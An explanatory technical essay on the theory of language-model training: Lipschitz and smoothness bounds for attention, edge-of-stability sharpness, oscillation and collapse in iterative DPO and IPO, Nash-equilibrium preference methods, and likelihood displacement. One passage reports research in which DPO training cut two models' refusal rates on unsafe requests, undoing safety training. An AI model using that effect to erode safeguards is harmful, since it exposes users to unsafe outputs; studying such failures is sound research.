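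Layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, removes this problem. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points out that it confines the inputs of every attention layer except the first to an ellipsoid. Attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that a model has only finitely many possible inputs, so bounded inputs are a mild assumption in practice. A Lipschitz constant therefore exists, but Kim and colleagues warn that it can be too large to help. The bounds collected in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) grow with sequence length and input size.

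Bounded inputs don't make attention Lipschitz in its weights. Suppose the two tokens are 1 and −1, and a is the product of a query weight w_q and a key weight w_k, as in a real attention layer. The output for the first token is then

f₁ = tanh(w_q w_k)

At w_q = 0, the slope with respect to w_q is w_k, and nearby the curvature reaches about 0.77w_k². With the same inputs and w_k = 100, the slope is 100 and the curvature reaches about 7,700. Finite Lipschitz and smoothness constants therefore require a limit on the weights.

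Continuity in the inputs still matters for training, because changing an early layer's weights changes the inputs of every later layer. A network's sensitivity to its early weights therefore depends on how much later layers magnify changes, as *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) explains. A standard residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so it can double a change even if the block alone cannot enlarge one. In a network with 64 such blocks, a simple layer-by-layer bound allows a change in the first block's output to grow by a factor of 2^63, or about 9 × 10^18.

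### What a small Lipschitz bound costs

Newhouse and colleagues kept transformers within a chosen input Lipschitz bound throughout training. They capped the singular values of the weight matrices after every step, removed layer normalization, and rescaled the attention scores and residual connections. The table shows results for 145-million-parameter models trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

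| Proven Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (ordinary model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The small bound reduced accuracy by almost half. However, 10^264 is an upper limit obtained by combining worst cases from every layer, so the loss of accuracy doesn't prove that an accurate transformer must be extremely sensitive. The small activations suggest that the model operates far from those worst cases. The true Lipschitz constant could be much smaller, but computing it exactly is intractable for networks of this size.

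At a smaller scale, making attention Lipschitz can leave performance almost unharmed. Kim and colleagues did this for all inputs by replacing the dot products in attention with squared distances and using the same matrix for queries and keys. In a character-level language model, the best test loss was 1.008, compared with 1.017 for ordinary attention. With a fixed learning rate, the modified model trained stably with 18 layers, while the ordinary one failed beyond 10.

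### Long answers

The last step of a language model, from logits to a token's log-probability, has small Lipschitz and smoothness constants. Its gradient with respect to the logits never exceeds √2 in length, and its curvature never exceeds ½. The large constants come from how the logits depend on the weights and from summing over many tokens.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if each token's gradient has norm at most G, the gradient for an answer of T tokens has norm at most TG. If the token gradients point in unrelated directions, the norm is closer to √T · G. For 1,000 tokens, that is about 32G instead of 1,000G.

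This difference explains why smoothness constants for DPO can grow with either the length of the answer or its square. Jiang gets linear growth by assuming that the correlation between token gradients decays geometrically with the distance between the tokens. Answers sampled from the current policy satisfy this assumption because the expected gradient of the next token's log-probability is zero given the text so far. The recorded answers used in DPO don't have this property. For example, if a recorded answer consists mostly of the policy's top choices, a weight that scales all the logits gets a gradient of the same sign from nearly every token. Subtracting the rejected answer's gradient may cancel part of the total, but isn't guaranteed to.

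How much a large constant matters depends on the theorem. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, compare the data needed to train one language model with the data needed for several specialized ones. They assume a Lipschitz constant for the next-token probabilities and multiply it by the maximum answer length to get a constant L_seq for the whole answer. Their bound on the number of samples is proportional to

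d · log(L_seq · B/ε) + log(1/δ)

where d is the number of trained parameters, B limits the size of the weights, ε is the target error and δ the chance of failure. If B/ε is 1,000, raising L_seq from 10 to 10^264 multiplies the first term by only about 67. In an optimization theorem, by contrast, a smoothness constant of 10^264 would require steps smaller than 2 × 10^(−264).

### Sharpness and the edge of stability

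The constant L in a smoothness assumption limits curvature everywhere in a region. Sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights, can be much lower than L and can be measured. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues tracked sharpness while training neural networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from the entire dataset. According to the summary of their finding in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then oscillates around that value. The loss no longer falls at every step, but it keeps falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

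When L = 2/η, the descent lemma no longer guarantees any decrease in the loss at each step. A smaller step size raises this threshold, but sharpness can then rise to the new threshold. The curvature a proof assumes therefore depends partly on the step size the proof is supposed to justify.

A loss with two weights shows how training can converge even when it starts above the sharpness threshold. The loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and its sharpness at such a point is w₁² + w₂². With η = 0.4, the threshold is 5. Gradient descent from (3, 0.34) starts beside a minimum with sharpness 9.1, so it can't converge there. The loss climbs from 0.0002 to about 7.6 in six steps, then falls sharply. The descent lemma covers none of the steps that take the weights to a different minimum, near (−0.84, −1.18), where the sharpness is about 2.1.

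Language models usually train with Adam, which averages recent gradients and divides each coordinate by its recent typical size, so the relevant curvature is the loss's curvature after the same rescaling. According to *Taming Curvature* (2026), the threshold is about 38/η when each average keeps 90% of the previous one, as is common. This is 19 times higher than for gradient descent because the gradients along an unstable direction alternate in sign, and averaging shrinks an alternating sequence by a factor of 19. Other optimizers need their own measures of curvature, and *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) defines one for Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a unit.

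Cai and colleagues tested over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and simulated training at step sizes around the real one. They found negative curvature throughout pretraining. After warm-up, it was at most a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature, but it still made the quadratic approximation diverge at every step size. These losses therefore violate the assumption of convexity even locally.

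When they compensated for the negative curvature, the approximation often stayed stable at the real step size but diverged at a slightly larger one. Training was thus at the edge of stability much of the time, but it left the edge when the learning rate fell far enough or the batches were small. Preference training generally uses much lower learning rates than pretraining, so it may stay below the edge too.

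However, preference training starts from a model whose sharpness has had a long time to grow. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) measured sharpness in published checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its measure is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next update raises the loss. After an early fall, sharpness increased throughout pretraining and the following stage of training on more selective data, while the learning rate declined. These measurements used the next-token prediction loss, so a preference loss could have different curvature at the same weights.

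This measure also shows how pessimistic a worst-case L can be for a single step. Earlier work that Kalra and colleagues cite found that the learning rate at which the loss first rises can be as high as 40/sharpness, rather than 2/sharpness. Similarly, the function 50x² + ½y² has a safe step size below 0.02, but at x = 0.001 and y = 1 the gradient points mostly along the flat y direction, and any single step smaller than about 1 lowers the loss. Repeating such large steps would make x grow without bound, so a proof about a whole run cannot rely on the larger single-step limit.

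### When curvature grows with the gradient

A fixed L rules out functions as simple as x⁴. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proposed a weaker condition to explain why gradient clipping speeds up training:

largest curvature, in absolute value ≤ L₀ + L₁ · (length of the gradient)

The function x⁴ is (L₀, L₁)-smooth with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1, meaning its curvature is at most L₀ plus L₁ times the size of its gradient. This condition allows high curvature where the gradient is large, so the safe step size shrinks as the gradient grows. Clipping reduces the step size in roughly this way. Starting from x = 10 with step size η = 0.1, ordinary gradient descent diverges. If the gradient is clipped to a magnitude of 1, x moves by 0.1 per step, reaches about 0.6 after 94 steps and then approaches the minimum without further clipping.

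The relaxed condition is more realistic for neural networks, but preference losses can violate it too. Suppose a two-layer network has margin u = w₁w₂ and labellers split evenly between two answers. The expected loss is ½ℓ(u) + ½ℓ(−u), where ℓ is the logistic loss. At w₁ = 0 the gradient is zero for every w₂, but the curvature in the w₁ direction is w₂²/4, which is 2,500 at w₂ = 100 and grows without limit as w₂ increases. So no bound on curvature that depends only on the size of the gradient can hold for all weights of this network.

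The example resembles LoRA, which adds the product of two small trainable matrices to each frozen weight matrix. One of the two normally starts at zero, like w₁. The relaxed condition can still hold if the other matrix stays bounded, but ordinary smoothness can then hold too, with a larger constant. Switching to the relaxed condition would also mean changing the proofs. Jiang's theorems, for example, use one L to set the step size for the whole run.

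### The usual defences

Su and Wu argue that their assumptions reflect routine practice rather than idealizations. They cite clipped rewards, weight decay, KL penalties, low-rank updates, gradient clipping and a maximum answer length. The length limit clearly holds, but the other defences need to be considered separately.

Clipping rewards bounds what the reinforcement learning step maximizes, but it also changes the objective. With a cap of 1, two answers that scored 3 and 10 become equally good. Clipping also doesn't limit how lopsided people's actual preferences are, and lopsided preferences are why rewards take many comparisons to learn. DPO has no separate reward to clip, and its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), has no lower limit when the probability of an answer can approach zero.

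Wu and colleagues justify bounded features by pointing to layer normalization and softmax. This is a good argument when only the last layer is trained, but the bound of 1 they assume is too small. A normalized vector with 4,096 entries of typical size 1 has length 64, which multiplies the smoothness constant of the DPO loss by 64², or 4,096. For answers of 100 tokens and β = 0.1, this raises the bound on the constant from 410 to about 1.7 million and lowers the safe step size to about 10^(−6). If training also changes earlier layers, the features depend on the weights being trained, and bounding their length doesn't bound how fast they change.

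Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Newhouse and colleagues explain that it strictly limits the size of the weights if the size of each update is also bounded, as with Muon. They give no such guarantee for AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. With bounded updates, a decay strength of 0.1 caps every matrix's largest singular value at 10, but a product of 64 such matrices can still magnify a change in its input by 10^64. In a short fine-tuning run, weight decay has little effect, since 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 10^(−6) and a decay strength of 0.1 shrink the weights by only 0.01%.

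Weight decay hardly changes the stability threshold either. Kalra and colleagues show that it lowers the threshold from 2/η to 2/η − γ, where γ is the decay strength. At η = 0.0003 and γ = 0.1, the threshold falls from 6,666.7 to 6,666.6.

**KL penalties and low-rank updates.** A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but very different weights can give the same policy. Multiplying an attention head's value matrix by a million and dividing its output matrix by a million changes no probability, so the KL divergence stays at zero, but the gradient with respect to the output matrix becomes a million times larger. Training is unlikely to reach such weights, but the penalty doesn't rule them out. LoRA limits the rank of the update and the number of trained parameters, but not the size of the weights.

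Gradient clipping changes the update but not the function, so it neither makes the function smooth nor bounds the policy's sensitivity to its parameters. For example, the slope of x⁴ at x = 10 is 4,000 with or without clipping. Su and Wu nevertheless write that clipping enforces bounded sensitivity, and Jiang mentions it as one way to meet the smoothness assumption.

Clipping can also violate another assumption in Jiang's theorems, that gradient estimates are correct on average. Suppose an estimate is 10 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Its average is 0.1, but clipping it to the range from −1 to 1 makes the average −0.8, so training moves in the wrong direction on average.

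Gradient clipping can limit how far the weights move during training. For plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 10^(−6) and gradients clipped to length 1, the weights move at most 0.001 in 1,000 steps. A proof could combine this limit with a smoothness bound for that small region. Adam weakens the argument because it rescales the gradients after clipping. If each of 7 billion weights moves by about 10^(−6) per step, a single step has length 0.08, and 1,000 steps in the same direction cover a distance of 84.

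### Does fine-tuning stay close enough to its start?

A network's outputs are approximately linear in its weights near the starting point. If fine-tuning stays where this approximation is accurate, the gradients at that point act as fixed features, and theory for linear models becomes relevant. The dot products between these gradients form the neural tangent kernel, which determines how much a training step on one example changes the output for another.

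In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023), Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to Adam and tested this description on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often behaved as the kernel predicts when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, which resembles the pretraining task. This is evidence that a pretrained network can be nearly linear over the distance that fine-tuning travels. But these tasks are much simpler than preference training, in which the loss depends on the probabilities of two whole answers.

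Whether a move is small enough for the linear model to be accurate depends on how much the outputs have to change. Let g be the length of the initial gradient of the log-odds between two answers, k the curvature of those log-odds along the direction of travel, and c the required change in them. The linear model predicts a move of length c/g, and its relative error is about kc/(2g²).

The same network can be almost linear from one starting point and far from linear from another. Suppose, for example, that the log-odds are θ² and have to rise by 10. From θ = 10, the linear model gives a step of 0.5, which raises them by 10.25, an error of 2.5%. From θ = 1, it gives a step of 5, which raises them by 35 instead of 10.

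In DPO, a margin of u requires a change of u/β in the log-odds, so a margin of 1 requires a change of 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. Starting from θ = 10, the error is 2.5% in the first case and 25% in the second. Data with only one label per pair keep pushing the margins up, so the approximation eventually fails unless training stops early. Long answers can help because small changes in many tokens add up to a large change in the log-odds. For example, a change of 10 spread over 100 tokens averages 0.1 per token.

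Even exactly linear logits don't guarantee that DPO converges to a good policy. The earlier model with one weight and two-token answers has linear logits, but training it from θ = 1 barely lowers the loss because each token has its own normalizer. Linear logits also wouldn't remove the flat regions in the reinforcement learning step, which occur even with a tabular policy.

Fine-tuning may also have to move a model far from its starting point to be useful. Kalra and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 for a billion tokens on mixtures of mathematical and general web text. They checked whether each combination of mixture and learning rate kept the model in its "pre-trained basin", the region where the loss on the original data stays low. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was typically highest outside the basin, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test,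 held up best inside it. The result shows that staying near the starting point can conflict with learning the new task. It doesn't refute the kernel view, because a model can leave the basin while its outputs remain nearly linear in the weights. The training was supervised, without the KL penalty that keeps an RLHF policy near its reference.

A developer who has saved the weights from before (θ₀) and after (θ₁) preference training can test the linear approximation directly. For each pair of answers, the linear model predicts a margin of ∇u(θ₀) · (θ₁ − θ₀). Calculating this takes about as much computation as a few ordinary evaluations of the network. Comparing the predicted margin with the actual one gives the error for that run. Repeating the test at checkpoints during training would show when the approximation starts to fail.

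## Does repeated training on a model's own answers settle down?

Repeated training provably settles down if the KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy is strong enough compared with how lopsided people's preferences are. If the penalty is weak, or the reference policy changes along with the model, training can circle endlessly when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or collapse onto the top answer when there is a clear ranking. Newer methods that aim for an equilibrium avoid the circling, but most of their guarantees cover only tabular policies.

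### A new target in every round

In iterative preference optimization, the current model writes answers, people or an AI judge compare them, and training on these comparisons produces the model that writes the next answers. Some developers also replace the reference policy with the latest model after each round. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that this replacement changes the DPO objective. If noisy labels distort one model, the distortion carries over to the next round through the reference policy.

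A one-round theorem shows at best that training reaches the minimizer of that round's loss. It leaves open whether the minimizers of successive rounds approach anything. (Bilevel methods such as SAIL avoid this question because they optimize a single objective throughout.)

Even in the best case, with Bradley-Terry labels, a tabular policy and exact minimization, the effects of repeated DPO rounds accumulate. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, it adds r/β to every answer's log-probability, up to a constant, where r is the answer's reward. After t rounds, the policy is the RLHF optimum for the original reference and a penalty of β/t. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. A reward error that recurs in every round accumulates in the same way.

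### The update from one round to the next

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues analysed what happens without the Bradley-Terry model. They consider one prompt with K possible answers and assume that the probability P(y, y′) of preferring y to y′ is known for every pair. They mainly study IPO because its optimum has a closed form. Let w_t(y) be the chance that y beats an answer drawn from round t's sampling distribution. The next policy is then

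π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(w_t(y)/β)

The setting α controls how far the reference follows the model. At α = 0 the reference stays fixed, and at α = 1 it is always the latest model. A second setting, λ, is the share of sampled answers that come from the current model. The rest come from a fixed source. Chen and colleagues define β as the inverse of the usual KL penalty weight, so the usual β = 0.1 is 10 in their notation. The formulas here use the usual β.

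If the process settles, the final policy satisfies

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = w(y)/(β(1−α)) + constant

Partly refreshing the reference therefore has the same effect on the resting point as reducing the penalty from β to β(1−α). At α = 1, there is no penalty for moving away from the original reference.

### Three answers in a cycle

Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 80% of comparisons. Let β = 0.1, α = 1 and λ = 1, and let the first model give A half the time and B and C a quarter each. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of comparisons, B 42.5% and C 57.5%. Relative to A's weight, the update multiplies C's by e^0.75 and B's by e^(−0.75), so C becomes the most common answer, at 46%. The table continues the calculation.

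| Probability | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 44% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2% | 28% | 89% |
| B | 25% | 10% | 7% | 42% | 93% | 98% | 72% | 11% |
| C | 25% | 46% | 83% | 57% | 7% | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.002% |

Once C dominates, B gains because it beats C, and then A gains because it beats B. The shares would stay constant only if A, B and C each had a third, and training moves away from that point.

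For a three-way cycle in which each winner is preferred with probability ½ + a, Chen and colleagues prove that the process oscillates around this point if

α² + (aλ/β)²/3 > 1

Near the resting point, each round keeps a fraction α of the deviation and adds a perpendicular component aλ/(β√3) times as large as the original deviation. The left side is the squared length of the new deviation relative to the old one. At α = 1, it exceeds 1 for any cycle and any β, as long as some of the data come from the current model. With a fixed reference, a = 0.3 and λ = 1, it exceeds 1 only when β is below about 0.17. With these settings and β = 0.5, the same starting policy moves to 33%, 28% and 38%, then to 31%, 34% and 34%, and approaches a third each.

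Chen and colleagues also prove convergence from any starting policy, for any preferences, if α + λ‖P − ½‖/(2β) < 1. The norm is the largest singular value of the matrix with entries P(y, y′) − ½, and their general bound on it is (K − 1)/2. With that bound, the condition is practically impossible to satisfy for a language model, but the dependence on K is avoidable. Let D be the largest difference between two policies' log-odds for any pair of answers. The absolute differences between their probabilities then sum to at most D/2. If every preference probability is within a of ½, the gap between any two answers' win rates differs by at most aλD between the policies. One round of training therefore multiplies D by at most α + aλ/β, and the process converges if this factor is below 1.

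The improved condition is still strict. With a fixed reference, β = 0.1 and all answers from the current model, it requires that no answer beat another in more than 60% of comparisons. Taking half the answers from a fixed source raises the limit to 70%.

### A clear ranking

Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 70%. A's win rate is then 0.1 above B's, and B's is 0.1 above C's, whatever mix of answers they are compared against. With β = 0.1, α = 1 and equal starting probabilities, each round multiplies the odds of A over B and of B over C by e. A's probability rises from 33% to 67%, 87% and 95% over the first three rounds and reaches 99.3% after five, although 40% of people prefer B to A. With a fixed reference, the process stops after the first round, at 67% for A, 24% for B and 9% for C.

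Chen and colleagues prove that this collapse always happens at α = 1 when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. For α below 1, the other answers always keep some probability, but the lower bound they prove on the top answer's probability approaches 1 as λ/(β(1−α)) grows.

The paper's results do not support its conclusions that more on-policy sampling promotes collapse and that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent it. In the example, λ has no effect, and in the paper's simulations a larger λ slightly raised the final entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. The reference also keeps its full weight in the resting-point formula when α is below 1. The printed bound omits the reference term, so it can fail. When the better of two answers wins 60% of comparisons, with β = 0.01, α = 0 and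 λ = 0.5, the bound guarantees that answer a share of about 60%. But if the reference favours the worse answer by e^15 to 1, the process settles with the better answer at 0.7%. The paper's version for DPO includes the missing term.

### DPO and the simulations

DPO has no closed-form update, but it oscillates and collapses in the same way. It fits log-odds, which near 50% change four times as fast as the probabilities IPO uses, so the instability condition in the three-way cycle becomes α² + 16(aλ/β)²/3 ≥ 1. With a fixed reference, λ = 1 and 80% preferences, DPO is unstable for any β up to about 0.69.

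The convergence theorem for DPO is much weaker than the one for IPO. Its condition on β divides by the square of the lowest probability with which any answer is sampled, so the theorem gives no guarantee when all answers come from the current model. With four answers and half the data from a uniform source, β must be above 128.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 sets of four answers. For each pair in a set, they picked one of the five attributes at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. Only 118 sets contained a cycle, while 4,924 were strongly transitive.

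They then ran the update formulas for 3,000 rounds without training a language model. Under IPO, oscillations in the cyclic sets grew on average as α and λ/β increased, though results varied widely between sets. Policies for the strongly transitive sets became nearly deterministic. Under DPO, α affected the oscillations much less. In separate runs on two example matrices, the patterns persisted when they estimated each preference from only five simulated comparisons.

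These simulations confirm the formulas on less regular matrices, but the cycles arise because different pairs of answers are compared on different attributes. Scores on a single attribute always put the answers in a consistent order, and no labeller actually made cyclic choices.

### Aiming for an equilibrium

When no answer beats all the others, a policy can still win at least half its comparisons against any other policy by mixing answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) makes such a policy the goal. It treats alignment as a game in which two policies each write an answer and the preferred answer wins. The target policy is the game's Nash equilibrium, and in the three-way cycle it gives each answer a third of the time.

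A KL penalty changes the equilibrium slightly and makes it unique. The regularized equilibrium satisfies the resting-point formula above with α = 0 and λ = 1, so it is already the resting point of iterative IPO when the reference is fixed and the model trains only on its own answers. Nash methods add a reliable way to reach it.

Convergence guarantees don't rule out collapse to a single answer. If one answer beats every other in pairwise comparisons, a model at the equilibrium without a KL penalty always gives that answer, even if it wins only narrowly.

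### Average and last policy

Many older algorithms for such games guarantee only average-iterate convergence, meaning that the average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium. Individual policies can still be far from it. In the cycle, the probabilities averaged over the start and seven rounds are 28%, 45% and 27%, and no answer beats this mixture more than 55% of the time. But A beats the model from round 5 in 79% of comparisons.

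Using the average policy means storing every model and picking one at random for each answer. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one such method, INPO, with the average policy as its output. Developers normally deploy the final model, so they need last-iterate convergence, a guarantee for the last policy itself.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) converges by taking a trial step before each real one. It measures win rates against the trial policy, then uses them to take the real step from the original policy. This corrects for the rival policy's next update, which causes the circling.

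*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), which uses the previous round's win rates as a forecast. The table, based on the paper's comparison, gives the number of steps needed to come within δ of the equilibrium without a KL penalty, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Policy covered | Steps | What each step requires |
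|---|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | Average | 1/δ² | One gradient update |
| MPO (2024) | Last | 1/δ² | Solving an inner optimization problem |
| EGPO (2025) | Last | 1/δ | One gradient update |
| OMWU (2025) | Last | log(1/δ), after an initial phase | One gradient update |

The omitted constants greatly affect how many steps and comparisons training needs. EGPO's theorem assumes a tabular policy and a step size η of at most 1/(β + 2K + 1), where β is the regularization strength and K is the number of possible answers. Each step multiplies the distance to the regularized equilibrium by 1 − ηβ. At β = 0.1 and the largest allowed step size, reducing that distance 2.7-fold takes about 71 steps for three answers, but about 2 × 10^471 for 10^470 answers. Noisy win rates also add error that further steps cannot remove. With three answers, lowering this remaining error to a KL divergence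 of 0.1 takes about 220 comparisons per answer for every trial step and every real step.

OMWU's theorem assumes an equilibrium that gives every possible answer a positive probability. Every answer, including gibberish, must then win exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. The assumption also fails whenever one answer beats all the others. Even when it holds, the bound on the initial phase contains 1/ε⁶, where ε is the lowest probability in the equilibrium, so ε = 0.01 contributes a factor of 10^12.

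*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) proves that OMWU converges with a small constant step in any smooth game that is convex for one player and concave for the other, with no such condition on the equilibrium. However, Chen, Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that last-iterate convergence can be arbitrarily slow for a class of methods including OMWU, even with two actions.

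These games are convex and concave in the players' probabilities, but not in a network's weights. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is closer to practice because it analyses parameterized policies. It proves last-iterate convergence with high probability for a self-play policy gradient equivalent to online IPO. However, it also finds a possible stability problem and adds a proximal step, which keeps each update close to the previous policy.

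### Are preferences cyclic in practice?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. It also shows that cycles arise in a probability model under mild conditions on how labellers' preferences vary, but it does not count cycles in real labels.

Experiments on cyclic preferences often use artificially constructed cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) made four test sets of 216 to 363 examples from UltraFeedback by comparing one pair of answers on honesty and another on helpfulness. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) used a similar construction.

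Zhou and colleagues report non-transitive behaviour among models they trained with six algorithms, using a preference model in place of human judges. MPO had a lower win rate against the reference policy than Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, but beat Nash-MD directly. This violates strong transitivity but isn't a cycle, and all six methods and the reference can be ranked consistently from the full table of win rates, with EGPO first.

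AI judges provide more direct evidence. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a language model's choices can form cycles when it is repeatedly made to pick between options, and explains these cycles as the result of a mixture of several consistent rankings. A pipeline with an AI judge could therefore meet the conditions for oscillation, but how often this happens is unknown.

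### Does diversity fall over the rounds?

The evidence for falling diversity is stronger. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that the variety of wording, meaning and equations in models' solutions fell steadily over rounds of iterative DPO. All three also fell under iterative supervised training, which has no preference loss, so the mechanism of Chen and colleagues can't be the only cause.

Label errors can also make repeated training harmful. *Mind the Gap* (2024) repeatedly trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 on its own solutions to school mathematics problems and tracked the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This chance fell when a larger model checked the solutions, because training concentrated on wrong answers that the checker had accepted. It did not fall when the true answers were used as labels. The model may still have collapsed onto a single correct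 solution, which this measure would not detect.

Diversity can also fall before any loop begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of models that went through the same three stages. One line lost most of its diversity during DPO. The other lost most of its diversity during the earlier supervised stage, and DPO then slightly increased it on three mathematics and coding tasks.

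Developers can counteract the decline in diversity. In *DIVE* (2025), selecting training data for variety preserved more diversity than plain iterative training, and the advantage grew with each round. *Formal Disco* (2026) trained models on their own formally verified programs while maximizing the entropy of four program features, such as the number of annotations and the structure of loops. Entropy tended to rise from round to round, and after five rounds the programs were more varied than the initial set on nearly every measure.

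## Do the guarantees predict how training behaves?

Convergence theorems for DPO correctly predict that training lowers the loss. They don't predict that preferred answers often become less probable during training, or that answers can get worse while the loss is still falling, though both problems are well documented. Theories that track how training on one answer changes other answers are better at predicting the first problem. Idealized theory has also correctly ranked some samplers and losses, but other explanations fit those results about equally well.

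### Predictions that could turn out wrong

An upper bound on the number of steps is hard to refute. If a theorem guarantees a result within 5 × 10^13 steps, a run that takes a million or a billion steps is consistent with it. A test needs a prediction that a measurement could contradict, such as how fast an error shrinks, which of two methods does better, when training fails, or what happens when a setting changes.

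Some of the theory's predictions have passed such tests, including the rate for bilevel reward learning and the vanishing of policy gradients when all likely answers earn similar rewards. A correct prediction is stronger evidence for a theory if competing theories predict something else.

### Preferred answers that lose probability

Several groups noticed before 2025 that DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that this effect, called likelihood displacement, requires neither a large dataset nor long answers. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on a single prompt, with a preferred and a rejected answer of one token each. At its lowest, the probability of the preferred token was 21 to 96 percentage points below its starting value.

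When training lowers the probability of the preferred answer, the harm depends on which other answers become more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but harmless variants such as "yes" gained. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and the tokens that gained most included the opposite answer, "Yes".

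Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, ranking refusals above answers that complied. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training requests before DPO and 33.4% afterwards. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models' rates dropped similarly on held-out requests. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and much of the training therefore taught the models to prefer one refusal to another.

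### Why a low loss doesn't rule this out

The DPO loss stays the same if the probabilities of both answers shrink by the same factor. A small example shows how a theorem can hold while the preferred answer's probability falls toward zero. Suppose a model computes the logits of Yes, No and Never as dot products of a hidden vector h with the fixed vectors (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−3, 0). Labellers prefer No to Never, β is 0.1, and training changes only h. The gradient of the margin with respect to h is β times the No vector minus the Never vector, or β(2, 1), so gradient descent moves h in the direction (2, 1).

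| | Start | Later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector h | (0.5, 4) | (2.5, 5) | (4.5, 6) |
| Probability of Yes | 4.7% | 50% | 95% |
| Probability of No | 94.6% | 50% | 4.7% |
| Probability of Never | 0.6% | 0.002% | 0.000001% |
| DPO margin | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The margin is linear in h, so the loss is convex and smooth, and gradient descent with a small enough step provably brings the loss to zero. The probability of No also goes to zero. A bound on the loss, the margin or the gradient can't rule out this drop in probability. A bound on the RLHF objective J could, but it would require data that cover Yes, and no label in this example involves Yes.

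### Similarity between answers

When DPO trains a tabular model on a single preference pair, it raises the preferred answer's logit and lowers only the rejected answer's. Tabular theory therefore predicts that the preferred answer becomes more likely, which is the opposite of displacement.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general rule. One gradient step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model implies, so an answer that wins every comparison should always gain probability. When Kim and colleagues trained a language model on a single pair, the preferred answer gained probability as predicted, and so did an answer with a similar meaning. After one step on a whole dataset, however, many preferred answers lost probability. The proof ignores how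 training on one answer affects another, and Kim and colleagues attribute part of the drop to such correlations between answers.

Razin and colleagues build these correlations into their theory. They treat the hidden vectors and the tokens' output vectors as freely adjustable parameters, and training as gradient flow. For one-token answers, two things push the preferred token's probability down. One is a large dot product between the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. The other is the presence of other probable tokens whose output vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Both occur in the example above. The dot product of No and Never is 3, which is larger than the squared length of No (2), so moving h lowers the logit of No. The vector for Yes has a positive dot product with the difference, so its logit rises.

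Changes to the output vectors have the opposite effect because they directly raise the preferred token's logit. For one-token answers, displacement can therefore occur only if training changes the hidden vectors. Theorems about training a last layer on frozen features hold those vectors constant.

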